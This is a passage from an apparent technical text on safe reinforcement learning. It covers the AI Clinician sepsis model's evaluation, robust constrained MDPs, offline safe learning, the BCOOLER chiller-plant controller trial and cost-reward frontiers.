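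Few patients receive treatment that matches the evaluated policy at every step of a long sequence. Suppose a courier tossed a fair coin before every trip to choose a route, and we want to evaluate the policy of always taking the slow route for 18 trips, as many decisions as there are four-hour periods in three days. On average, only one sequence in 262,144 consists entirely of slow trips, and the rest get zero weight. To avoid zeros, Komorowski and colleagues evaluated a softened policy that takes the recommended action 99% of the time. This keeps the other patients in the calculation, but a few patients can still dominate the estimate.

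They built 500 models and selected the one with the highest lower bound on its estimated value. The highest of 500 bounds is likely to be high partly by luck, so the test on a separate database of 79,073 admissions is more informative. In that test, the doctors' treatment had a median estimated value of 56.9 and the AI's policy 84.5, on a scale from −100 to 100. A value of 84.5 corresponds to a mortality of roughly 8%, about half the 16.4% who actually died in hospital. Changing the doses of two familiar kinds of drug would therefore have to prevent about half the deaths, which seems too large an effect to accept on this evidence.

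Mortality was also lowest among patients whose doses were close to the recommended ones. This is weak evidence for the recommendations, because patients who are easy to treat may both receive typical doses and survive.

### Four hazards and a penalty of 30 points

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, examined the AI Clinician's safety separately from its estimated value. With clinical experts, they defined four decisions that are likely to be harmful and counted how often doctors had made them in the records:

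| Hazard | Patients at risk | Share of these decisions that were hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no fluid and no vasopressor | Low blood pressure | 53.7% |
| Maximum vasopressor dose | High blood pressure | 2.5% |
| No fluid | Low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins | 53.8% |
| Maximum fluid dose | Normal blood pressure, but signs of fluid overload | 37.4% |

They then retrained the system with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision, a figure they found by trial and error. Across 984,269 data points, doctors had made one of the four hazardous decisions at 21,489, the original AI recommended one at 20,079, and the retrained AI at 18,929. The retrained AI's total was 12% lower than the doctors' but only 6% lower than the original AI's.

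Festor and colleagues use the term "safety constraints" for a fixed penalty, and most of the hazardous recommendations remained after they added it. A filter that checked each patient's blood pressure before displaying a dose could block all four hazards by construction. It would need a rule for choosing a replacement dose, and it might be too strict, because a label of "unsafe" based on a few recorded variables is an estimate. Some patients with bleeding around the brain need an unusually high blood pressure, and doctors seem to have tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. The data probably also still included some dying patients whom doctors had deliberately left untreated.

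The policy's estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90 after retraining, and the doctors' treatment had an estimated value of 0. Festor and colleagues caution that these values depend on the reward function, which the penalty had changed. They did not estimate what happened to patients after safe and unsafe decisions, so the study provides evidence about compliance with four rules but not about survival.

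### Variables missing from the records

Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, point out two ways the AI Clinician's model could lead to bad recommendations. Because the model ignores earlier states, the system could recommend sudden changes in vasopressor doses, contrary to usual practice. Electronic records also miss some of the fluid that patients lose, so the system might recommend more fluid for a patient who a doctor can see is already waterlogged. The designer can address the first problem by adding the previous dose to the state, but can't add fluid losses that nobody recorded.

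Unrecorded variables are most damaging when they also influenced the decisions. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* notes that reinforcement learning from clinical records assumes there are no such variables, which is rarely true.

In the courier example, suppose one day in four is icy, and the fast route fails on 4% of dry days and 28% of icy ones, which averages to the usual 10%. The records come from an experienced driver who avoided the fast route on icy days, and they don't include the weather. The fast route's recorded failure rate is therefore 4%. With 10,000 recorded trips, the 95% upper bound is about 4.3%, below the owner's cap of 5%, and more data of the same kind would only bring the bound closer to 4%. An agent that relies on this bound will take the fast route every day and fail on 10% of its trips.

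### Doctors who see the advice

The AI Clinician only advises, so its effect also depends on how doctors use its recommendations. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) showed written cases to 86 intensive care doctors. Seeing the AI's dose moved their fluid prescriptions by 90 millilitres per hour on average, compared with doctors who saw no advice. Adding a simple explanation had no additional effect.

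Doctors can also act as a safety filter. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) gave 38 doctors in a simulated ward a mixture of safe and unsafe dose recommendations, which the researchers had written themselves. The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe doses and 29% of the safe ones. The unsafe doses were extreme, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that doctors may be less reliable at catching subtler errors.

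*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) evaluated another, newer sepsis model, which compares each patient with the most similar past patients. On 6,928 patients not used in its training, following the model's advice had a higher estimated value than the doctors' own decisions. The advantage was significantly smaller for patients with abnormal signs in several organ systems, for whom the estimate slightly favoured the doctors. Severity of illness alone made no such difference. A plausible reason for the model's weaker results in these patients is that unusual patients have few close matches in the data.

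Sivaraman and colleagues gave six complex cases to 228 doctors. Without advice, 47.1% of the doctors' choices were treatments that an expert panel rated optimal. With a single recommendation, the share was 56.3%, though the increase was not statistically significant. Always following the recommendation would have given only 31.8%, but doctors often adjusted a poor recommendation to a better neighbouring dose. This suggests that one cannot judge an advisory system by its recommendations alone.

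None of these studies measured what happened to patients who received the advice. The AI Clinician's first evaluation, XP1, showed recommendations for real patients to off-duty doctors, so the advice could not affect treatment. The second was to run the system in real time at the bedside in four British intensive care units, according to Veeva's trial listing, *AI Clinician XP2*. AI Analytics' *AI Clinician XP2* lists a target of 64 participants and an unknown status, with no update since February 2023. The 2026 review calls the lack of prospective randomised trials of "AI clinicians" a major barrier to their use.

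### The courier with a hundred trips per route

Even perfect records leave statistical uncertainty, and allowing for it lowers the reward. Suppose the owner does not know the failure rates but has records of 100 trips on each route, with ten failures on the fast route and one on the slow route. The estimates happen to equal the true rates, 0.10 and 0.01. Planning with these estimates would give the usual mixture and a reward of 7.78, but the owner would have no assurance that the true failure rate stays below 0.05.

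A cautious owner can plan with upper bounds. The 95% upper bound for the slow route is the failure rate p at which one failure or none in 100 trips would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ + 100p(1 − p)⁹⁹ = 0.05

This gives p ≈ 0.0466. The same calculation for ten failures or fewer gives 0.1637 for the fast route. If q is the share of fast trips, the cap becomes

0.1637q + 0.0466(1 − q) ≤ 0.05

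so q can be at most 0.0034/0.1171 ≈ 0.029. The average reward is 6 + 4q ≈ 6.12. The courier takes the fast route about once in 34 trips, and its true failure rate is 0.013, a quarter of what the owner allows.

| Trips per route | Upper bound, slow | Upper bound, fast | Share of fast trips | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.047 | 0.164 | 2.9% | 6.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.017 | 0.117 | 33% | 7.32 |
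| 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.105 | 41% | 7.64 |
| Rates known | 0.010 | 0.100 | 44.4% | 7.78 |

Each tenfold increase in data cuts the loss to between a quarter and a third of its previous value, so the first thousand trips reduce the loss far more than the next nine thousand.

With little data, the result depends heavily on luck. The slow route has a 26% chance of failing at least twice in 100 trips. Its upper bound is then above 0.05, and no mixture of the two routes can be shown to be safe. Each bound in the table holds with 95% confidence on its own. To be 95% sure that both hold, the owner could use 97.5% bounds, but the slow route's bound after a single failure is then 0.0545, so again no mixture can be shown to be safe. The owner then has to collect more data, accept a lower confidence or not send the courier.

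### Planning for the worst plausible model

The owner's calculation is a small robust CMDP. In general, the designer collects all transition models that are consistent with the data in an uncertainty set 𝒫 and solves

maximise min over P in 𝒫 of J_r(π, P) subject to max over P in 𝒫 of J_c(π, P) ≤ d

The policy must meet the limit under every model in the set, so it will also meet the limit in reality if the true model is in the set. Vignola and colleagues apply the same logic by requiring a policy to be safe under every sampled model.

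*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes a simple way to build the set. The set contains every model whose transition probabilities each differ by at most ε from those estimated from the counts, and ε can be larger for transitions with fewer observations. Other sets limit the overall distance between the model's transition distribution and the estimated one.

The choice of distance affects safety. Ganguly and Ghosh (2025), in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP*, analyse three distances. Total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, allows the worst-case model to move some probability to any state. KL divergence and the chi-squared distance allow only outcomes that have nonzero probability in the central model. If that model comes from counts and the slow route happened not to fail in its 100 trips, every model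 in a KL or chi-squared set will give failure zero probability, however large the set's radius.

The computation is manageable if the set is rectangular, meaning that the worst case for each state and action can be chosen independently of the others. The courier's two upper bounds form such a set. The resulting plan is more cautious because it is based on the worst case occurring on both routes at once. Without rectangularity, even deciding whether a given policy's worst-case return falls below some level can be NP-hard, as Grand-Clément shows with a reduction from the Hamiltonian cycle problem.

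### Why prices can fail in a robust CMDP

An ordinary CMDP has zero duality gap because a single memoryless policy can match the visit frequencies of any mixture of two others. Visit frequencies depend on the transition model, so when the transitions are uncertain, a policy that matches the mixture under one model may not match it under another.

An agent tries either a left or a right door and, if it gets into the room behind, presses either a red or a blue button. Entering the room earns a reward of 1, and pressing the dangerous button incurs a cost of 1. The designer has two models. In one, only the left door opens and the red button is dangerous. In the other, only the right door opens and the blue button is dangerous. The expected cost must be at most 0.1 under both models.

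Suppose a memoryless agent tries the left door with probability x and presses red with probability y. Its expected cost is xy under the first model and (1 − x)(1 − y) under the second. For a given x, the larger of these costs is smallest when y = 1 − x, which makes both equal to x(1 − x). The worst-case reward is the smaller of x and 1 − x. To keep the cost at 0.1, the agent must try one of the doors only 11.3% of the time, so its worst-case reward is 0.113.

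The Lagrangian's lowest upper bound is 0.2, at a multiplier of 2. At that multiplier, always trying the same door and tossing a coin both score 0.2, while the best permitted policy scores 0.113. No multiplier makes that policy maximize the Lagrangian, just as none did for the solution to the cosine problem. The duality gap is 0.087, even though Slater's condition holds.

An agent that remembers which door it used can do much better. It tosses a coin to choose a door, then presses blue if it came in on the left and red if it came in on the right. It earns 0.5 under either model and never presses the dangerous button. More generally, the gap disappears if one fixed model applies throughout and the policy may use memory, because choosing between two policies by a coin toss at the start averages their results under every model. Ganguly and Ghosh prove that memoryless policies can fall short even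 with rectangular sets, since the best last action may depend on how much cost the agent has already incurred.

The algorithm adds the remaining budget to the state and works backwards from the last step. For each state and action, it draws samples of the next state, builds an uncertainty set around the sample counts, and calculates the worst-case reward and cost. At each state and budget, it then solves a small linear program whose solution needs to mix at most two actions. If no choice meets the limit, the algorithm picks the action that violates the limit least.

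They prove that, with high probability, the resulting policy exceeds the limit by at most ε in the worst case. Its reward is within ε of that of the best policy that respects the limit on every possible run, provided that such a policy exists. For total variation, on the order of |S||A|H⁵/ε² samples are enough, where H is the number of steps, though fewer might do. For a problem the size of the AI Clinician's, with 18,750 state-action pairs, 18 steps and ε = 1 on a total of at most 18, this is about 35 billion samples before constants and logarithms. The method also has to be able to sample any action in any state, which is possible in a simulator but not in a hospital.

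### Learning under a cost limit from a fixed dataset

Offline safe reinforcement learning uses only existing records. A deep offline method trains one network to predict reward and another to predict cost. It then looks for a policy with high predicted reward whose predicted cost is within the limit, often using a Lagrange multiplier.

Ordinary Q-learning tends to fail when it learns from recorded data alone. Its update uses the action with the highest estimated value in the next state, and among actions missing from the data, that action is often the one with the largest error. An agent that can act would try the action and correct the estimate, but an offline agent can't. With a cost limit, the search favours actions with underestimated cost as well as overestimated reward. Offline methods therefore keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour, or lower the predicted reward and raise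 the predicted cost of unfamiliar actions.

Even with these precautions, the policy's true cost may still exceed the limit, because the multiplier enforces the limit only on predicted cost. A designer can get a statistical guarantee by setting some records aside and training on the rest. The designer then uses the reserved records to calculate an upper confidence bound on the policy's true cost, adopts the policy if the bound is within the limit, and otherwise keeps the old one. With a 95% bound, a given unsafe policy has at most a 5% chance of being adopted.

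The bound holds only if the records are independent, the probabilities with which people chose each action are known or well estimated, no hidden variable influenced both choices and outcomes, and conditions stay the same. With long sequences, the bound may also be too loose for any new policy to pass the test. The test is most useful for policies that differ modestly from what people already do.

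Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot's ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) discusses VentPilot, a system that recommends ventilator settings. Patients whose care resembled its recommendations had 5.0 more days without a ventilator in one hospital's records and 3.1 more in another's. An analysis of recorded data also favoured VentPilot's policy over the doctors' decisions. The essay stresses that nobody had assigned patients to treatment guided by VentPilot, so the additional days are an association and don't establish that the system helped.

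### Invariant sets from data

To build a safe action set, a designer needs to know only which next states are possible. One approach is to assume a form for the dynamics and a bound on the measurement error, then keep every model that fits all the data. A set that is invariant under all of these models is also invariant under the true one.

In the example of the car approaching a wall, the designer may not know how strong the brakes are. In three tests, half a second of full braking reduces the measured speed by 2.45, 2.52 and 2.48 metres per second, and each measurement is off by at most 0.1. The true reduction must then lie between 2.42 and 2.55, so the brakes slow the car by at least 4.84 metres per second each second. At 20 metres per second, the car therefore needs at most 41.3 metres to stop, while the true distance is 40. The set of states in which a car at speed v has at least v²/9.68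 metres left before the wall is invariant under full braking. This set is slightly smaller than the largest possible one, and further tests can enlarge it.

The guarantee is absolute as long as the assumptions hold. The three tests do not account for brakes that weaken when hot or for wet roads.

Another approach is to learn a candidate set, perhaps with a neural network, and test it on new transitions. If the system stays inside the set in all 1,000 independent tests, the designer can be 95% confident that the probability of leaving in one step is below about 0.3%, for states drawn the same way as in the tests. This approach needs no model, but its guarantee is much weaker than invariance. If the probability were 0.3% at every step, the system would have a 95% chance of leaving within 1,000 steps.

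With finitely many states, the designer can list the next states seen after each action in each state and work backwards to find the safe actions, as for a shield. Ganguly and Ghosh define safe actions this way, with the remaining budget as part of the state. If the list of possible next states is complete, the resulting policy respects the limit on every run. They warn that a list estimated from samples can miss a rare next state, so their main algorithm does not use one. To have a 95% chance of seeing an outcome with a probability of 1%, the designer needs about 300 records of that state-action pair. For 18,750 pairs, that means at least 5.6 million records, spread evenly across the pairs.

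### Testing a data-built safe set

A learned safe action set may mistakenly include actions that lead to failure, or exclude so many safe actions that the agent cannot complete its task.

To test for the first error, the designer should freeze the set and then collect new data, especially near its border and for state-action pairs with few records, because a random sample of ordinary operation will mostly cover easy cases. Whole runs are better evidence than single steps, though confirming a low failure rate takes thousands of runs. Some of the test data should come from a season, hospital or machine not used to build the set, because randomly splitting one dataset leaves the same gaps in both parts.

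The second error is easiest to measure in a simulator where the largest safe set is known, by calculating what share of that set the learned set covers. On a real system, the designer can count how often the learned set would have excluded actions that experienced operators took repeatedly without harm, and how often it leaves no action available. For the courier with 100 trips per route, such a count would show that the permitted share of fast trips is less than a tenth of the safe share.

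If hidden variables may have influenced past decisions, only an experiment can show whether a new policy works better than the old one. Engineers can alternate a machine such as a chiller between the old and new controllers. For a sepsis system, doctors would have to randomly assign patients to be treated with or without its advice. If the advice reduced hospital mortality from 16.4% to 14.4%, a trial would need about 5,100 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

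## A safe action set learned from data in two real buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes BCOOLER, a controller built by DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane, and the problems that arose when it ran real cooling systems. One system cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other cooled a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. BCOOLER maximises reward under constraints. It learns a model from the plant's own records and chooses only among actions that the model predicts will be acceptable.

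### The chiller plant as a decision process

A chiller plant pumps cold water through a building to absorb heat from the air. Chillers remove that heat from the returning water, and cooling towers release it outdoors. Fixed rules normally determine which machines run and each machine's setpoint, a target value such as a water temperature. BCOOLER replaced these rules, while simpler controllers still kept each machine at its setpoint.

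Every five minutes, BCOOLER receives a state of 50 measurements, which Luo and colleagues selected from 176. Its action has 12 dimensions, including chiller temperatures, pump flow and the number of cooling towers. The reward is minus the energy the plant uses in those five minutes.

There are 59 constraints on actions. For example, a chiller's setpoint must lie between 40 and 52 °F. The software can check these before it acts, so it can always enforce them. Another 24 constraints apply to later sensor readings, such as the temperature of the water leaving the plant. These also depend on the weather and on how much cooling the building needs, so BCOOLER can only predict them. The problem is to

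maximise E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ] subject to x ≤ aₜ ≤ y and c(sₜ, …, sₜ₊ₕ) ≤ u

where x and y bound the action, c is for instance the highest reading of one sensor over the next h steps, and u is the limit for that reading. Unlike the cap in an ordinary CMDP, each limit here has to hold all the time and not only on average. In practice BCOOLER looks three steps (15 minutes) ahead without discounting, partly because facility managers find a fixed horizon easier to understand than a discount factor.

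### Filtering by the disagreement of ten networks

With 50 mostly continuous measurements, hardly any state occurs twice, so BCOOLER cannot estimate transition probabilities by counting. Instead, it uses ten neural networks, each of which takes a state and a possible action and predicts 25 numbers: the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes, and the highest or lowest value of each of the 24 limited readings. The networks have the same structure and training data, but they start from different random weights and are trained on the data in different orders. Their predictions tend to differ more where data are scarce. BCOOLER uses the mean μ of the ten predictions as its estimate and their standard deviation σ as a measure of uncertainty.

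At each step, BCOOLER then does the following:

- It generates about 100,000 actions that satisfy the action constraints, most of them close to the current settings.
- It drops every action for which μ_c + ασ_c > u for any limited reading c. For a lower limit, the margin goes the other way.
- On 95% of steps, it carries out the remaining action with the lowest μ_E + ασ_E, where E is energy use.
- On the other 5%, it explores by choosing at random among the remaining actions, favouring those with a low μ_E − ασ_E, which are uncertain but might save energy.

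Even an exploratory action has to pass the filter, so this is a form of action masking with a learned check.

An invented example shows the effect of α. Suppose the water leaving the plant must stay at or below 45 °F, and only three actions are available. The networks agree about power but not about temperature:

| Action | Predicted power (kW) | Predicted highest temperature (°F) | σ (°F) | Temperature tested at α = 1 | Temperature tested at α = 2 |
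|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 44.5 | 1.0 | 45.5 | 46.5 |
| B | 430 | 44.0 | 0.6 | 44.6 | 45.2 |
| C | 480 | 42.5 | 0.4 | 42.9 | 43.3 |

At α = 0, all three actions pass and the controller picks A. At α = 1, it rejects A and picks B, which uses 7.5% more power than A. Action A may be safe, but the networks' predictions for it are too uncertain for it to pass. At α = 2, only C passes, and it uses 20% more power than A. Above α = 6.25, no action passes. BCOOLER used α = 1 in the trials.

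σ measures only how much the networks disagree, which is not the whole prediction error. If it were, and errors followed a bell curve, a margin of one standard deviation would be large enough 84% of the time. When a crowd arrives or the weather changes suddenly, the same action can lead to warmer water than usual, but ten networks that all predict the usual temperature will still agree closely. The networks can also share a mistake, and the search favours actions whose temperature they have underestimated, as also happens in offline learning. Changing α therefore makes the controller more or less cautious, but α has no known error rate attached to it, unlike the confidence bounds on the courier's routes.

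The filter also does not meet the strict definition of a safe action set, because it checks only the next 15 minutes. A chiller, for example, must not switch on and off more than once in two hours, so before stopping one, the controller must predict that the others can handle the load for that long. Luo and colleagues used hand-written rules to set how many chillers run.

If no action passes the filter, or if BCOOLER breaks a limit by more than a tolerated amount, the plant's old rules take over. Operators can also switch back to them at any time. The old rules serve as a backup policy, though without a proof that they can restore every limit from every state. That seems acceptable in a chiller plant, where the managers tolerated small violations, but it would not be for the car approaching a wall.

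### Alternating days

At each site, control of the plant alternated daily between BCOOLER and the old rules for three months. Luo and colleagues compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and demand for cooling, then averaged the differences, weighting them by the time the plant spent in each combination. They left out the two hours after every switch so that one controller's effects would not be attributed to the other.

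BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than the old rules at one site and 13% less at the other. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) assigns the 9% to the university and the 13% to the mixed-use complex, based on the order in which Luo and colleagues introduce the sites. The old rules had been tuned in preparation for the trial, so the savings over an untuned plant would probably be larger.

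Some of the savings came from running the cooling towers harder, which gave the chillers colder water to release heat into. The chillers then saved more power than the extra power the towers used. The old rules had kept this water at a fixed temperature. Savings were smaller in hot weather and at high demand, when the machines run close to full capacity and there are fewer settings to choose from. The trials ran while the weather was changing between warm and cool, so average savings over a year with a hot summer could be lower.

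BCOOLER met the 24 observation constraints most of the time, about as often as the old rules did. Neither controller met all of them all the time, partly because some limits were too tight. The similar rates are good evidence that BCOOLER did not save energy by breaking limits more often, though it may have saved some by running closer to them.

The reward covers only the chiller plant, so if warmer water made the fans inside the buildings use more energy, the savings figure would not include it. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, analyse a similar error that arises when researchers control a few rooms and ignore the heat that flows in from the rooms next door. In their simulated example, heating one room cost 18% less, but heating the whole building cost only 1.5% less. Of 80 field studies in commercial buildings,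 46 controlled only part of a building, and none of those explicitly corrected for this heat flow. BCOOLER ran whole plants, so this error does not apply, but measuring the fans as well would have made the result more convincing.

### Constant logs, conflicting limits and drifting sensors

The first serious problem was that Luo and colleagues had less than a year of data from the old rules, which always chose the same action in the same situation and never changed many of the settings. A network could therefore predict energy use well from the state alone, and the early networks did. Their prediction error was low, but they were useless both for choosing between actions and for filtering them. If all ten networks ignore a setting, they predict the same temperature for every value of it, and σ may not reveal the problem.

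The team found the fault by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the predictions moved as expected. For instance, two chillers should use more energy than one at a low cooling load, but less at a high load. The team collected a few dozen such relationships from engineers and from the data, and used the average error on these tests as the main criterion for deploying a new model. To make the networks respond to the actions, they removed many of the other inputs, even though this sometimes increased the ordinary prediction error.

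Some effects were still missing, such as how the number of condenser water pumps changes energy use. The team then trained only on data BCOOLER had collected itself, and discarded about ten times as much data collected under the old rules. The action filter therefore depended partly on live exploration and had the least relevant data at the start, when mistakes were most likely. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes the same lack of variety in records from data centres under rule-based control.

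At some steps, BCOOLER also found no permitted action, which the team traced to contradictory constraints. At others, the constraints blocked an action that BCOOLER preferred and that the old rules produced. The team worked with Trane to relax the limits. Facility managers could easily say whether a given situation was acceptable, but they had never had to write down every rule in advance. One limit on a water temperature was a formula with two minimums and a maximum nested inside each other, and some of its terms changed over time.

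Advocates of cost limits argue that people find limits easier to state than penalty weights. This is plausible for a single limit such as 45 °F, but much less so for 83 constraints that must be compatible in all weather.

Finally, the plant kept changing. Chillers lose efficiency as dirt and minerals build up and regain it when someone cleans them, and sensors drift until someone recalibrates them. Retraining every day helped BCOOLER adapt. In one case, a chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45 °F. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47 °F so that the main sensor would read 45 °F. Luo and colleagues count this as a success, which it was if the main sensor was right. If that sensor was reading too low, the error let BCOOLER run the water warmer than the managers intended, and a learned filter could not prevent this because it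 can only enforce limits on sensor readings.

### Firm limits on uncertain predictions

Luo and colleagues considered both hard and soft constraints, but found it "very hard to elicit specific penalty values" from the managers and impossible to guarantee limits on future readings. They compromised by applying hard limits to predicted readings. The trial shows that this can work in practice with a fallback and a lot of manual adjustment, but not that a penalty would have done worse.

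Two simulation studies make that comparison. Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026), in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, gave two controllers the same building model and the same solver. One had to keep the predicted temperature of every room within its comfort range, and the other paid a penalty w for each degree outside it. The score combines discomfort, energy cost and carbon emissions, and lower is better:

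| Treatment of comfort | Score in 30 training scenarios | Score in 48 new buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | 8.50 | 11.06 |
| Penalty, w = 100,000 | 8.50 | 11.06 |
| Penalty, w = 10,000 | 8.48 | 11.49 |
| Penalty, w = 3,000 | 9.14 | 52.97 |

A large enough penalty on the excess gives the same result as a hard limit, as the theory of exact penalties predicts. But the penalty weight that worked best in the training scenarios was too low for some of the new buildings, because the Lagrange multiplier differs between buildings and climates. A penalty tuned at the university might therefore have failed at the shopping complex.

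They also trained PPO agents with a fixed penalty, with an adjusted penalty, or with actions projected onto a predicted safe set. After 50,000 steps, or about six months of operation, the first two agents caused roughly 150 times as much discomfort as the third. The agent with the adjusted penalty took about 11 years' worth of steps to match the third agent's overall score, though it ended up well ahead. A simulator can supply that much experience, but managers of a real plant expected BCOOLER to match the old rules within a few weeks, which is a strong practical reason to filter actions.

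In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) compared hard and soft comfort limits for a simulated heat pump. Even the controllers with hard limits violated them, because the house could start out too cold or too warm and had no cooling. In such cases a "hard" limit has to become a very large penalty or, as with BCOOLER, a handover to another controller. Switching from the largest ordinary penalty to a hard limit raised energy use by 7 to 33%, whereas the energy use of the three algorithms tested differed by at most 2% at that penalty. A comparison between two controllers can therefore mislead if they treat the limits differently.

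The 9% and 13% savings cannot be attributed to any one component, because BCOOLER differed from the old rules in its learning algorithm, margins, exploration and use of the cooling towers. Luo and colleagues report no ablations, tests that change one component at a time, because each version would have had to run long enough to cover a range of weather. So we cannot tell from the trial how much the uncertainty margin improved safety or increased energy use. A simple new rule for the cooling towers might also have achieved part of the savings.

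Each controller ran for about 45 days at each site. Testing α = 0, 1 and 2 alongside the old rules for the same length of time would take six months per site. Since α also changes how BCOOLER ranks actions by energy, the experimenters would need to vary the margin in the filter separately.

### Later deployments

Rawat classifies the trial as two live field experiments "rather than a broad durable rollout". Live tests were rare then and still are, at least relative to the number of simulation studies. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites a review by Wang and Hong in which only 11% of studies had been tested in a real building, and *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from deployments has not kept up with the algorithms.

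In the closest later test, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a controller on existing records and ran it for 2,000 hours in a commercial data centre (*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*). It saved 14–21% of the cooling system's energy without violating any safety or operating limit. For safety, they added a penalty to the reward that starts to rise just below the temperature limit and grows almost in proportion to the excess above it. Because the records lacked variety, they also built knowledge of the room into the network, including which cooling units affect which sensors.

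A well-chosen penalty can thus keep a real system within its limits, at least for 2,000 hours. Because violations were not acceptable in the data centre, Zhan and colleagues ran ablations and compared methods in a separate test room with 22 servers and one cooling unit.

Companies have reported several other deployments:

- Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports 20% less energy for supply fans and 4% less water in one pilot region.
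- Phaidra, which sells a reinforcement learning service for cooling plants, describes a demonstration at one of four chiller plants belonging to the drug maker Merck.
- Amazon's *Trane Technologies and AWS collaborate to accelerate energy efficiency and building decarbonization* (2025) reports energy savings of nearly 15% at three grocery warehouses, with more than 30 further sites planned. The controller comes from BrainBox AI, a company that Trane's parent acquired.

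None of these repeats the BCOOLER trial, and the companies have an interest in good results. In August 2026, Trane Technologies (2026) announced a different kind of controller, which uses a learned model of the building to plan ahead and replans at every step. Early tests showed savings of up to 19%, and field trials are next.

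## How much reward does safety cost?

The BCOOLER trial could not show how much energy the controller's safety margin cost. The courier's price of safety is easy to calculate, because every policy is a mixture of two routes. If we plot average reward against the probability of failure, the slow route is the point (0.01, 6) and the fast route is the point (0.10, 10). The mixtures form the straight line between them:

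reward = 6 + 44.4 × (failure rate − 0.01)

This line is the courier's frontier, the highest average reward available at each level of risk. Its slope is the penalty per failure at which the two routes are equally good.

### Every rule's answer on the frontier

The rewards in this table leave out any penalties:

| Rule | Share of fast trips | Failure rate | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 100% | 0.10 | 10 |
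| Penalty of 30 per failure | 100% | 0.10 | 10 |
| Penalty of 60 per failure | 0% | 0.01 | 6 |
| Penalty factor of 100 on the excess above 0.05 | 44.4% | 0.05 | 7.78 |
| Cap of 0.05 on the average failure rate | 44.4% | 0.05 | 7.78 |
| Probabilistic shield with a limit of 0.05 | 44.4% | 0.05 | 7.78 |
| CVaR of at most 0.4 at the 5% level | 11.1% | 0.02 | 6.44 |
| Cap of 0.05, using upper bounds from 1,000 trips per route | 33% | 0.040 | 7.32 |
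| Cap of 0.05, using upper bounds from 100 trips per route | 2.9% | 0.013 | 6.12 |
| Risk of at most 0.05 on every trip | 0% | 0.01 | 6 |
| No risk at all | Stays at home | 0 | 0 |

Each of these rules earns the most reward possible at its resulting level of risk. They differ only in how much risk they allow, and the same limit can produce quite different rewards. A limit of 0.05 gives a reward of 7.78 if it caps the average risk, 6.12 if the owner has to justify it with 100 trips per route, and 6 if it applies to every trip. A policy can also lie below the frontier. The third route from the discussion of penalties earns 7 with a failure rate of 0.05, which is 0.78 less than the mixture with the same risk.

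The option of staying at home adds a much steeper stretch to the frontier. Between home and the slow route, reward rises by 600 per unit of failure probability, compared with 44.4 between the slow and fast routes. Removing the last percentage point of risk therefore gives up far more reward than removing any other.

An owner who can estimate the harm of a failure in units of reward should accept more risk as long as the frontier's slope is greater than that harm. The slow route is best for any harm between 44.4 and 600, so a rough estimate is often enough. This rule leads to a corner of the frontier unless the harm exactly equals a slope. The mixture at 0.05 therefore makes sense mainly when someone else has set the limit, as with the city that withdraws licences.

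In larger problems the frontier has many corners and looks like a curve. If the agent may use randomised policies, the slope never increases as the limit rises, so the designer can look for the point beyond which more risk adds little reward. Trained policies may lie below the true frontier, so a plot of their results can overstate how much reward the agent must give up for safety.

### One policy for many cost limits

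Drawing a frontier by training a separate policy for every limit takes a lot of computing time. A budgeted MDP avoids this by making the limit an input to the policy. Boutilier and Lu introduced the model in 2016, and *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (Carrara, Laroche and colleagues, 2019) extended it to continuous states and unknown dynamics.

Their agent receives a state and a budget β, then chooses an action together with a budget for the next step. A neural network predicts the expected reward and expected cost of each option. The agent plots the options as points, with cost on one axis and reward on the other, and keeps those on the upper edge of the convex hull. If two neighbouring points on this edge have costs c₁ ≤ β < c₂, it picks the costlier one with probability

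p = (β − c₁) / (c₂ − c₁)

The expected cost is then exactly β. For the courier, β = 0.05 gives p = 0.04/0.09 = 0.444, the usual mixture. Lowering β to 0.02 gives p = 0.111 without retraining the agent. In training, the agent starts each episode with a random budget, so the data include both cautious and risky behaviour.

The method has weaker convergence guarantees than ordinary Q-learning. The usual Bellman update brings any two value estimates closer together, so repeating it leads to a single answer. Carrara and colleagues prove that the budgeted update can instead move two estimates apart by an arbitrarily large factor. It is guaranteed to bring them together only if the slope of expected reward against expected cost is below 1/γ − 1, or about 0.01 at γ = 0.99. The updates did converge in their experiments on a simulated dialogue system and simulated driving.

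The agent also passes on the same budget whichever state comes next. Suppose a unit of risk earns a reward of 10 in one possible next state and 1 in another. The agent would do best to save its budget for the first state, which McMahan's agents can do but this one can't.

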